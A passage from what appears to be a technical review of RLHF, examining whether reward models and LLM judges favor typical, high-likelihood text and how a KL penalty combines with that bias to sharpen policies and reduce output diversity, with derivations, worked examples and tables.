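Sensitivity to model styles could still contribute to double counting. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that RLHF performs better when the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. Sharing a base model makes it more likely that the reward model inherits a preference for the kind of text the reference policy tends to produce.

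### Language models as judges

Several studies have tested whether language models acting as judges prefer likely text. A judge is given a question and one or more answers, and it rates the answers or chooses one, usually without special training as a reward model. Developers use these ratings and choices to label preference data, so a judge's bias can pass into a reward model.

In an early test, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries of 100 news articles with experts' ratings of the same summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5. It used GPT-3 to measure the summaries' perplexity. Both GPT-4 and the experts tended to rate summaries with lower perplexity as more coherent, but the tendency was much stronger in GPT-4. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15,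 and those it gave a 5 averaged 5.34. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36.

GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable (lower-perplexity) articles, but the experts did not. If this were because such articles are easier to summarize well, the experts' ratings should have shown the same pattern.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also compared judges with people, using answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' responses. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity under the judge, then calculated how often the judge and the users picked each answer. Most judges responded more strongly than people did to the same difference in perplexity. The human choices are a rough control for quality, because if judges favored likely answers only because those answers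 were better, people should favor them about as much.

This study began with the observation that GPT-4 favors its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, but most of the open models they tested preferred low-perplexity answers about as strongly when another model had written them. They concluded that judges favor their own writing because it is familiar.

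A newer and better controlled test supports part of this conclusion. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families in both orders, producing 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. They were also more predictable to that judge, with a typical probability per token of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families.

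The researchers then added the difference in likelihood to a regression that already controlled for the answers' estimated quality, length and style. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Likelihood also predicted support, with a coefficient of 0.144 per standard deviation. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, being one standard deviation likelier raises an answer's expected support from 50% to about 54%. Awuni and colleagues caution that the 61% drop is not the share of the same-family effect caused by likelihood, since a common cause could make an answer both more predictable and better.

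The effect is smaller than in the HelpSteer ratings, where the corresponding figure for people was about 59%. The two aren't directly comparable, partly because the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which pulls the estimate toward zero. They also measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each answer.

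### Jargon and "delve"

Other evidence suggests that feedback can favor uncommon words. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had GPT-4o rewrite each altered answer into a plain version for comparison, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

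The reward models preferred the jargon more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. The training data slightly favored jargon too. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Reward models can evidently exaggerate a slight tendency in their training data, in this case a tendency toward rarer words.

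Vague answers produced similar disagreement, but this result may well suggest the opposite, since broad claims that something "supports health" are probably easy to predict. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured neither word frequency nor likelihood, so their results are only indirect evidence about typicality. Technical terms that are rare in English can also be quite likely in a medical answer.

Language models overuse some uncommon words, most famously "delve". Tom Juzek and Zina Ward studied such words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), using Meta's Llama. They identified words whose overuse might come from training on human feedback. They then imitated the feedback procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words.

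A simple preference for typical text can't easily explain this. Suppose a reference policy uses "delve" 20% of the time and "explore" 80% of the time in otherwise identical responses. A sharpening exponent of 1.5 would reduce the share of "delve" to about 11%. For its share to grow, something else in the reward has to favor it, such as an impression of sophistication. But if supervised fine-tuning has already made "delve" common in the reference policy, a preference for the word is compatible with a preference for text that is likely under that policy. The example is therefore stronger evidence against a general frequency bias than against typicality bias.

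### Which kind of typicality the evidence supports

The table compares the studies by what they measured.

| Study | Measure of familiarity | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2025 | Word frequency in English | A frequency bias in one-word answers, with large differences between prompts |
| Christian and colleagues, 2026 | Word probabilities in one model family compared with another | Inheritance of preferences that distinguish one starting model from another |
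| Fein and colleagues | Likelihood under one model relative to nine others | Weak preferences for and against particular model styles |
| Stureborg and colleagues | Perplexity under GPT-3 | A judge's preference for text that is typical under a related model |
| Wataoka and colleagues; Awuni and colleagues | Perplexity or likelihood under the judge itself | Judges' preference for text that is typical under their own probabilities |

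Of these studies, only those on judges measure likelihood in context without subtracting what language models have in common, and the judges are not trained reward models. The results therefore make a positive α plausible for reward models but don't provide an estimate of it.

To estimate α, researchers would need to sample several responses to each prompt from the reference policy that the KL penalty will use. They could then test whether the reward rises with log π_ref(y | x) among responses to the same prompt, holding length and independent quality ratings constant. They would need the log-likelihood of the whole response, because the KL penalty uses that total. Awuni and colleagues recommend changing how predictable a response is while keeping its quality fixed, which would show whether predictability itself causes the higher score.

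## How do the two preferences combine in the training objective?

Suppose researchers measure a reward model's preference for typical text and find a positive α. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives the combined effect exactly if three conditions hold: the reward and the penalty measure typicality with the same model, both use the log-likelihood of the whole response, and training reaches the optimum. Real training may violate any of these conditions.

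### The sharpening exponent

Zhang and colleagues derive the result by substitution. Leaving out the noise term, which cancels, the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). With this reward, it becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp[(α/β) log π_ref(y | x)] × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The middle factor is the reference probability raised to the power α/β, so

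π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

In the exponent 1 + α/β on the reference probabilities, the 1 comes from the KL penalty and the α/β from the reward. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the reference probabilities are squared.

Suppose the reference policy gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the reward model has no bias toward typical text, the best policy keeps these probabilities. A larger exponent moves probability to the first answer.

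| γ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 (α = β) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 (α = 4β) | 92% | 7% | 1% |

The third answer's probability stays above zero for any finite γ. Similarly, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularized policy gives some probability to every action that its reference policy allows, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But this guarantee is weak, because it allows an answer's probability to fall to one in a million, at which point users will almost never see it.

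Other researchers produce the same kind of distribution on purpose to get better answers, although Zhang and colleagues consider it a cause of mode collapse. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's own log-likelihood as the whole reward, to improve the model without outside feedback. This is the case where r_true is zero and α is 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the resulting exponent as 1 + 1/β.

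### The price of an unusual answer

The exponent also determines how much better an unusual answer must be to compete with a typical one. If answer b is k times less likely than answer a under the reference policy, the best policy makes them equally probable when

r_true(b) − r_true(a) = (α + β) ln k

Without the bias, the required advantage is β ln k. Each unit drop in an answer's log-likelihood lowers the objective by β through the penalty and by another α through the biased reward.

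With α = β = 0.1, an answer that is ten times less likely must be better by 0.46 instead of 0.23. On the Bradley-Terry scale, labelers who judged only true utility would have to prefer it about 61% of the time instead of 56%. This difference is small, but k grows quickly with length. If each token of a 200-token answer is 10% less likely on average than in the typical answer, the answer must be better by 4.2 instead of 2.1, and labelers would have to prefer it 98.5% of the time instead of 89%.

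Some researchers object even to the preference for typical text that comes from the KL penalty alone. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that at β = 1 the trained policy reproduces the reward model's preference between two responses only if the reference policy gives both the same probability. It calls the discrepancy between the two models' preferences an algorithmic bias. A typicality term in the reward adds to this discrepancy whenever the two reference probabilities differ.

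Suppose the third answer in the earlier example is better than the others by 0.1, again with α = β = 0.1. Without the bias, its share would double from 20% under the reference policy to 40% under the best policy, making it the most common answer. With the bias, its share is only 24%, and the first answer remains the most common at 56%.

### A stronger penalty at a lower temperature

The formula for the biased optimum can also be written as

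π*(y | x) ∝ [π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_true(x, y)/(α + β))]^γ

The expression in square brackets is the best policy for an unbiased reward and a penalty coefficient of α + β instead of β. The bias therefore makes the policy more conservative, as a stronger KL penalty would. Raising the expression to the power γ then concentrates the policy on its most likely responses. This is like lowering the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors probable text, from 1 to 1/γ.

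In the example, the stronger penalty reduces the third answer's share from 40% to 29%, and the lower temperature reduces it further to 24%. Reversing only the temperature effect would restore some variety, but the third answer, which is the better one, would still have 29% instead of 40%.

The training objective splits in the same way:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r_true] − (α + β) KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α H(π)

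The last term penalizes entropy, so the biased reward pushes the policy toward less varied outputs. A regularizer that weights entropy and reference likelihood separately could in principle cancel both effects of α.

The exponent γ differs from ordinary temperature because it applies to whole responses, while temperature changes the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose half of the reference policy's jokes about coffee start with "Why" and always continue in the same way. The other half start with "My" and continue in 100 different, equally likely ways. Lowering the token temperature to 0.5 leaves the first word at 50% each. With γ = 2 for the whole response, the single "Why" joke has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, and the 100 "My" jokes have a weight of 0.005² each, or 0.0025 together. After normalization, the "Why" joke has 99% of the probability.

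Tomihari and Sato prove the general version of this result. Compared with token-level temperature, a whole-response exponent shifts probability away from tokens that leave many continuations open and toward tokens with more predictable continuations. For typicality bias, this means that a kind of answer can lose probability to a competitor that is equally common overall, because it comes in many versions.

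### What happens when the penalty gets weaker

If the reward is unbiased, reducing β can free the policy from the reference policy's bias toward typical text. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, when β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy supports. The extra reward a response needs to offset being k times less likely under the reference policy, β ln k, also approaches zero, so the policy eventually favors even a slightly better response.

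With a biased reward, the highest-reward response maximizes r_true + α log π_ref. As β approaches 0, the extra true reward an answer needs to offset being k times less likely under π_ref falls only to α ln k, while γ = 1 + α/β grows without limit. The table shows the third answer's share for two levels of advantage, with α = 0.1.

| β | γ | Better by 0.10, with bias | Better by 0.10, no bias | Better by 0.08, with bias | Better by 0.08, no bias |
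|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 24% | 40% | 21% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 48% | over 99.9% | 11% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 101 | 99.9% | about 100% | under 0.001% | about 100% |

The first answer is 2.5 times as likely as the third, so the third needs an advantage of at least 0.1 × ln 2.5, or about 0.092, to become the most likely answer as β approaches zero. An advantage of 0.10 is just enough, but at 0.08 the third answer's probability falls to nearly zero even though it is the better answer.

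A weaker penalty therefore concentrates the policy more on the top-ranked answer, but typicality still affects the ranking with weight α. A stronger penalty brings γ closer to 1, but it also penalizes unusual answers more. No value of β recovers the policy that an unbiased reward would produce.

### When sharpening improves answers

Sharpening improves the average answer if likelier answers tend to be better. Tomihari and Sato show that, as the exponent rises, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the current distribution, between true reward and log-likelihood. The same calculation applies to the biased RLHF optimum if α increases while β stays fixed, because the factor containing r_true doesn't change.

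In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, answered 50.8% of 500 competition-style problems correctly with ordinary sampling. An approximate method for sampling whole responses with an exponent of 4 raised accuracy to 71.4%, and the corresponding token-level temperature raised it to 68.3%. Sharpening left accuracy at zero in a network with random weights, where likelihood is unrelated to correctness. The researchers also tested artificial rewards with different relationships to likelihood, and the gain from sharpening rose roughly in line with the covariance.

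A capable model often assigns high probability to the correct answer to a math problem. But a request for a joke may have hundreds of good answers with no clear relationship between quality and likelihood, so sharpening mainly reduces variety and leaves average quality about the same. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a tiebreaker.

Even when the biased policy has a higher average true utility, it does worse on the objective the developers presumably wanted, true utility minus the KL penalty. The unbiased optimum maximizes that objective by definition, and the biased policy scores lower by β times the KL divergence from the biased policy to the unbiased optimum.

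### Converting the published estimate

The examples so far use convenient values of α. The HelpSteer regression gave an α̂ of 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B, but this estimate can't go straight into the formula for γ because it is a per-token figure, and the formula uses a coefficient for the whole response. Substituting it directly would give incorrect exponents of 6.7 at β = 0.1 and 58 at β = 0.01.

For a response of T tokens, raising the total log-likelihood by one nat (the unit when logarithms are natural) raises the per-token average by 1/T. The matching coefficient is therefore α = 0.57/T, or 0.00285 per nat for 200 tokens.

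| Length of all responses | α per nat | γ at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.01 | γ at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0114 | 1.11 | 2.14 | 12.4 |
| 200 tokens | 0.00285 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.00057 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.57 |

For 200-token answers, the usual β range of 0.01 to 0.1 corresponds to whole-response temperatures of about 0.78 to 0.97. Typicality bias would therefore sharpen the distribution noticeably at a β of 0.01 but only slightly at 0.1. Severe sharpening would require short answers or an unusually weak KL penalty.

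An exponent near 1 can still change the odds between two answers a lot. Suppose two 200-token answers differ by 0.6 in average log-likelihood per token, about one standard deviation among the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness. The bias adds 0.34 to the reward of the more typical answer, which multiplies its odds by about 30 at β = 0.1. But the answers' total log-likelihoods differ by 120, so the more typical answer is already e¹²⁰ times as likely under the reference policy. The bias increases the difference in log-likelihood by only about 3%.

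These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. They assume that the reward model has learned exactly the preference in the HelpSteer ratings, including whatever part of α̂ reflects clarity or length instead of typicality. They also depend on the scale of the reward, which is the Bradley-Terry scale in the regression. If a developer divides all rewards by ten and leaves β unchanged, both α/β and the influence of true utility become ten times smaller.

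The assumption of equal lengths also matters. If the reward depends on the average log-probability per token and lengths vary, each response has its own exponent, 1 + 0.57/(βT), and no single γ describes the policy. Using the total log-probability instead would favor shorter answers. With α = 0.00285 and a probability of 0.5 for every token, a 100-token answer would get a bonus of about 0.2 over a 200-token one. Since people tend to prefer longer responses, the average may describe labelers better, even though the formula for γ needs the total.

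The same mismatch appears in Tomihari and Sato's work. Their theorems use the log-likelihood of the whole response, but in their experiments they report per-token averages to compare responses of different lengths.

### Typicality under another model

The derivation also needs the same model in the reward and in the penalty. Zhang and colleagues write π_ref for both, but the reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. If the reward favors text that is likely under the base model, the optimum is

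π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

This is a product of two distributions instead of a power of a single distribution, and its effect depends on how well the two agree. The reference probabilities are again 50%, 30% and 20%, with equal utility and α = β. If the base model gives the same answers 60%, 30% and 10%, the optimum is 73%, 22% and 5%, which is sharper than squaring the reference probabilities. If the base model gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, the optimum is 34%, 31% and 34%, so the bias makes the policy more varied than the reference policy.

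Real cases probably fall between these extremes. If log π_base tends to rise by c for every unit of log π_ref, the average exponent on the reference probabilities is about 1 + cα/β. The remaining variation in log π_base acts as an extra reward for phrasing to which the base model assigns more probability than this trend predicts. Supervised fine-tuning is meant to change how a model responds, so c could be well below 1 for stock assistant phrases and closer to 1 for ordinary grammar.

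A frequency bias can work against the KL penalty. Suppose a reference policy writing a cardiology report uses "infarction" 80% of the time and "attack" 20% of the time, and "attack" is 20 times as common in English. If the reward includes the logarithm of word frequency with a weight of half β, the odds of "attack" rise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and its share grows from 20% to 53%. If the more common word were also more likely under the reference policy, the same bias would sharpen the distribution, so no single exponent describes the effect of a frequency bias in general.

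Scores other than log-likelihoods can also favor answers that are already likely. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. In their analysis, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that is larger the more seeing the correct answer raises the copy's probability for that response. This factor tends to be larger for common kinds of answers, because the sampled correct answer is more likely to resemble them.

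In a test on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. The self-distilled policy settled on whichever group the original model slightly favored, at every KL penalty strength tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both groups. Any reward that correlates with the reference policy's probabilities could have a similar effect, so estimating α only from log-likelihood might miss part of the problem.

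### Policies that stop short of the optimum

An idealized training method gives an exact answer for unfinished training. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update called mirror descent, which starts from the reference policy. For single responses with a fixed reward, and in the notation used here, each step is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(βη) × π_old(y | x)^(1 − βη) × exp(η r(x, y))

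where η is the step size. Applying this t times to the biased reward gives

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + sα/β) × exp(s r_true(x, y)/β), with s = 1 − (1 − βη)^t

The quantity s grows from 0 at the start of training toward 1. At each step, the policy is exactly the optimum for a larger penalty coefficient, β/s. The exponent is therefore below its final value, while the penalty for an unusual answer, (α + β/s) ln k, is above its final value. With α = β = 0.1 and η = 1, the exponent is 1.41 after 5 steps, 1.65 after 10 and 1.88 after 20, approaching 2. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a matching result for a related method with an entropy bonus, where the bound on the remaining error in the log-probabilities shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

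When β is small and training is short, the exponent is close to 1 + αηt, so it depends on how long training lasts and barely on β. Even with no penalty, a run that starts from the reference policy and stops early has this exponent, because the reference probabilities are counted once through the starting point and again through the biased reward. Dropping the penalty therefore stops the double counting only if training continues long enough to erase the influence of the starting point. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that models are rarely trained to convergence and typically stay close to where they started, even without an explicit penalty.

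Ordinary policy gradient methods, which are closer to what developers use, can follow a different path. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a simple model without a penalty, the log-odds between two answers i and j change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the first two answers, at 50% and 30%, both earn a reward of 1, and the third, at 20%, earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have a = 0.2. The first answer still gains on the second, because 0.5 × 0.2 is larger than 0.3 × 0.2. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this at first, since the policy hasn't yet moved away from the reference policy. At the optimum, the penalty would restore the original ratio of 5 to 3, but a run that stops early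 might be sharper than γ predicts.

The policy may also be far from the optimum in other ways. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the base model gives the best response with a probability of at least one in six. Policy gradient training then drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. Because the case was specially built, the theorem doesn't show how often real training behaves this way.

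Their remedy is to replace the reference policy with the latest policy from time to time. This makes training more reliable, but if the reward is biased, it would also compound the bias. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if every round reaches its optimum, k rounds give the same policy as a single round with a coefficient of β/k. The exponent on the original reference probabilities would then be 1 + kα/β. With α = β, it would be 2 after one round, 3 after two and 4 after three.

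The growth could be faster if developers also built a new reward model from each new policy, and each reward model favored text typical of that policy. The exponent would then double each round, to 2, 4 and 8. No one appears to have measured this. In the experiments on gradient regularization, replacing the reference policy worked better than keeping the original one and lowering β to match, although both methods have the same optimum in theory.

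## Can KL-regularized training lose diversity when the reward has no such bias?

A reward that favors typical text may make a model repeat itself after RLHF, but the training objective can also do this on its own. Even when α is zero and γ is therefore 1, the best policy may put most of its probability on a few answers. Whether this counts as a loss of diversity depends on the baseline. Some researchers compare the trained policy with the reference policy, while others compare it with the proportions of people who prefer each answer, or with an ideal in which all good answers are about equally likely.

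### Good answers with equal rewards

The formula for π* implies that responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) treats this as a defect. It calls a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability, a standard that many reference policies would already fail.

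Suppose a reference policy solves a problem with algebra 15 times as often as with geometry, and an automatic checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1. After ideal training, the ratio is still 15 to 1. Lowering β doesn't change the ratio, because both kinds of solution get the same reward.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a similar result for a policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad option. If REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, converges under a KL penalty, the good options keep the same proportions relative to one another as at the start. Dang and colleagues describe this as preserving diversity, but note that training can't create diversity that the initial policy lacked. Their result agrees mathematically with GX-Chen and colleagues' result, and the two groups differ only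 in the baseline they use to judge diversity.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reach a related conclusion for multi-step tasks. They trained a very small language model to find paths between points in a network, with a reward for any valid path. With a KL penalty, the probability of each next step settles at

q(step) ∝ q_base(step) × exp(p(step)/λ)

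unless it has already fallen to zero. Here λ plays the role of β, q_base is the probability before reinforcement learning, and p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. The penalty keeps a valid but unusual step from becoming extremely rare, and for the same reason keeps it from becoming common.

Wang and colleagues found that stronger penalties left the model with more distinct correct paths but lower accuracy on the training tasks. They conclude that the penalty helps when the original model is capable but can hold back a weak one.

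Overall entropy can fall even when the proportions among good answers stay the same. If a reference policy gives three good answers 45%, 27% and 18% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time, removing the wrong answer leaves 50%, 30% and 20%. The output has improved and each good answer is more common, but a diversity measure that counts wrong answers would show a decrease.

### Small differences in reward

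A reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better one over the other by exp(Δ/β). A gap of 0.1 corresponds to only 52.5% of labelers preferring the better response, but at β = 0.01 it multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* guarantees that no probability reaches zero, but this has little practical value when the factor is so large.

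A higher reward can also overcome a low reference probability, and β determines when. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a group of answers with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy as a group with a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at

β = (1 − 0.75) / ln 6.7 ≈ 0.13

As predicted, the trained policy favored the more common group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.1. According to the formula, the more common group's share of the pair drops below 10% once β falls below about 0.06. The range of β in which the policy often produces both groups can therefore be narrow.

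Learned reward models rarely give two equally good responses exactly the same score, and a scoring error of 0.1 is enough to produce the factor of 22,000. At a low β, noise in the reward can therefore cause mode collapse without any typicality bias. Such noise would favor an unusual answer about as often as a typical one, whereas typicality bias would consistently favor the typical answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a learned reward model from Skywork, then tested it on creative questions. The table compares the original model with two versions trained with the standard methods GRPO and RLOO. Higher numbers mean more variety.

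| Measure of variety | Original model | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| Meaning, from text embeddings | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Number of functionally distinct answers | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

Variety in meaning fell modestly, but variety in wording rose. The changes in the number of distinct answers are well within the margin of error. The optimum may be highly concentrated, but this run shows no dramatic collapse. The run also can't separate the effect of the objective from that of typicality bias, since the Skywork reward model might favor typical text.

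### When the policy departs from people's preferences

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues use a different baseline in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They want a policy to give each response as often as the reward model's preferences imply. The reference policy's odds distort these proportions even if the reward model represents people perfectly. For two responses at β = 1, the first response's share of the pair is

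p_RLHF = p_ref × p_reward / [p_ref × p_reward + (1 − p_ref) × (1 − p_reward)]

where p_ref is its share under the reference policy and p_reward is the proportion of people who prefer it.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a response that has a 10% share under the reference policy. Its share after ideal training is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%

Most raters prefer this response, but the policy gives the other one about six times as often. If the preferred response's reference share were 1%, its final share would be only 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a response's share approaches 0% or 100% because its share under the reference policy was already close to that value.

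The example depends heavily on β. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41, which a smaller β magnifies.

| β | Final share of the response that 60% prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.16 | about 60% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% |

In this example, the majority's choice is overrepresented at the values of β that developers usually use. The penalty and the reward happen to balance near β = 0.16, but that value would change with a different reference share or preference. Xiao and colleagues focus on β = 1. When they use smaller values, they treat r/β as the reward that represents people's preferences, which turns the 60% majority into a 98% majority at β = 0.1.

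Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to show that extreme reference probabilities occur in practice. For most pairs, the reference policy gave one response a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain part of this.

But these are probabilities of exact texts, and two answers that recommend tea in different words can also differ enormously in probability. So the finding doesn't show that one opinion is almost absent. To test for that, researchers would need to add up the probabilities of all responses that express each opinion.

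### Is matching people's proportions the right goal?

There is good reason to want a model's answers to reflect how opinions are distributed. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain asking a model whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. A model that always gave the majority's choice would not show whether the split is 51 to 49 or 90 to 10. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often assign more than 99% of their probability to the dominant opinion.

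They limit the goal to prompts that have no single correct answer. If 40% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, the policy shouldn't give it 40% of the time.

Even for matters of taste, when each user gets one answer, matching the spread of people's preferences suits fewer users than always giving the most popular answer. If 60% of people want coffee and 40% want tea, always suggesting coffee suits 60% of users, while suggesting each drink in proportion to its popularity suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Variety is more valuable when a user asks for several suggestions or a researcher wants to simulate a population, so the right target depends on what the answers are for.

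Matching preferences over individual responses also makes the policy depend on how many responses express each opinion. Suppose people like coffee and tea equally, but the available responses include one that recommends coffee and three that recommend tea, all with the same reward. A policy that matches the reward model's preferences would give each response a 25% probability, so it would recommend tea 75% of the time.

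When Xiao and colleagues dropped the reference policy and trained OPT-1.3B directly to match the reward model's preferences, its perplexity rose to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF, and it struggled to write natural sentences. They suggest that the reward model scores meaningless texts too highly, and that there are vastly more meaningless texts than meaningful ones. The reference policy distorts the balance of opinions but also keeps the output readable, and their practical method still uses it to decide which responses count as normal text.

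### Would the other direction of KL help?

Some researchers attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. They call the standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the policy's own. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response the reference policy could produce, so it seems well suited to preserving variety.

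This reputation comes partly from fitting simple distributions. When a single bell curve has to approximate a target with two peaks, minimizing the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this difference can disappear when the fitted distribution is flexible enough to match the target exactly, because both divergences then reach zero at the target itself. If the target has only one peak, minimizing either divergence produces a distribution with one peak.

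Using the forward KL as a penalty also differs from minimizing a forward KL to a chosen target. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL to a target because its examples come from existing data rather than from the policy. In RLHF with a forward KL penalty, the policy still learns from a reward on its own responses. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient generally doesn't match the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

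If the reference policy can already produce a response with the highest reward, the best policy under the forward penalty is

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep the reference policy's odds here too. Xiao and colleagues find the same influence of the reference policy across a broader family of penalties, the f-divergences, that includes both directions of KL.

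The two directions do respond differently to unequal rewards. The table uses the earlier example of three answers with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, where the 20% answer has a reward 0.1 higher than the others. It shows that answer's share at the optimum.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 92% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99% |

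At β = 0.01, the two lower-scoring answers together keep about 8% of the probability under the forward penalty, compared with 0.02% under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty reduces their share less when β is small because a reward gap changes the odds through a ratio instead of an exponential. As β falls, it still concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answer, while the odds between the other two stay at 5 to 3.

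Two papers from 2026 put more emphasis on the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL's tendency to reinforce the first successful solution a policy finds. Its method approximates minimizing a forward KL to a target distribution over sampled responses. *The Choice of Divergence* argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL for tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, models often become more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

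These arguments can be right about training without contradicting GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis of the optimum. A policy that finds one solution early may stop sampling the others, and a different divergence could slow this down. Choosing a new target distribution can also increase variety, but that differs from reversing the KL penalty.

### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse in diversity to maximizing expected return, the average reward of the policy's own responses. They argue that this favors common answers over equally good rare ones, which makes collapse inevitable, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

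Their proof of this feedback covers an objective without a penalty. Adding the KL penalty replaces each answer's reward r in the update with

r − β log(π/π_ref)

An answer's penalized reward falls as the answer becomes more common than it was under the reference policy. This pushes the policy toward the optimum π*, where all answers have the same penalized reward and the pressure disappears. With exact updates and enough training, a positive β therefore prevents the policy from collapsing completely onto one of several equally good answers, in line with Dang and colleagues' result.

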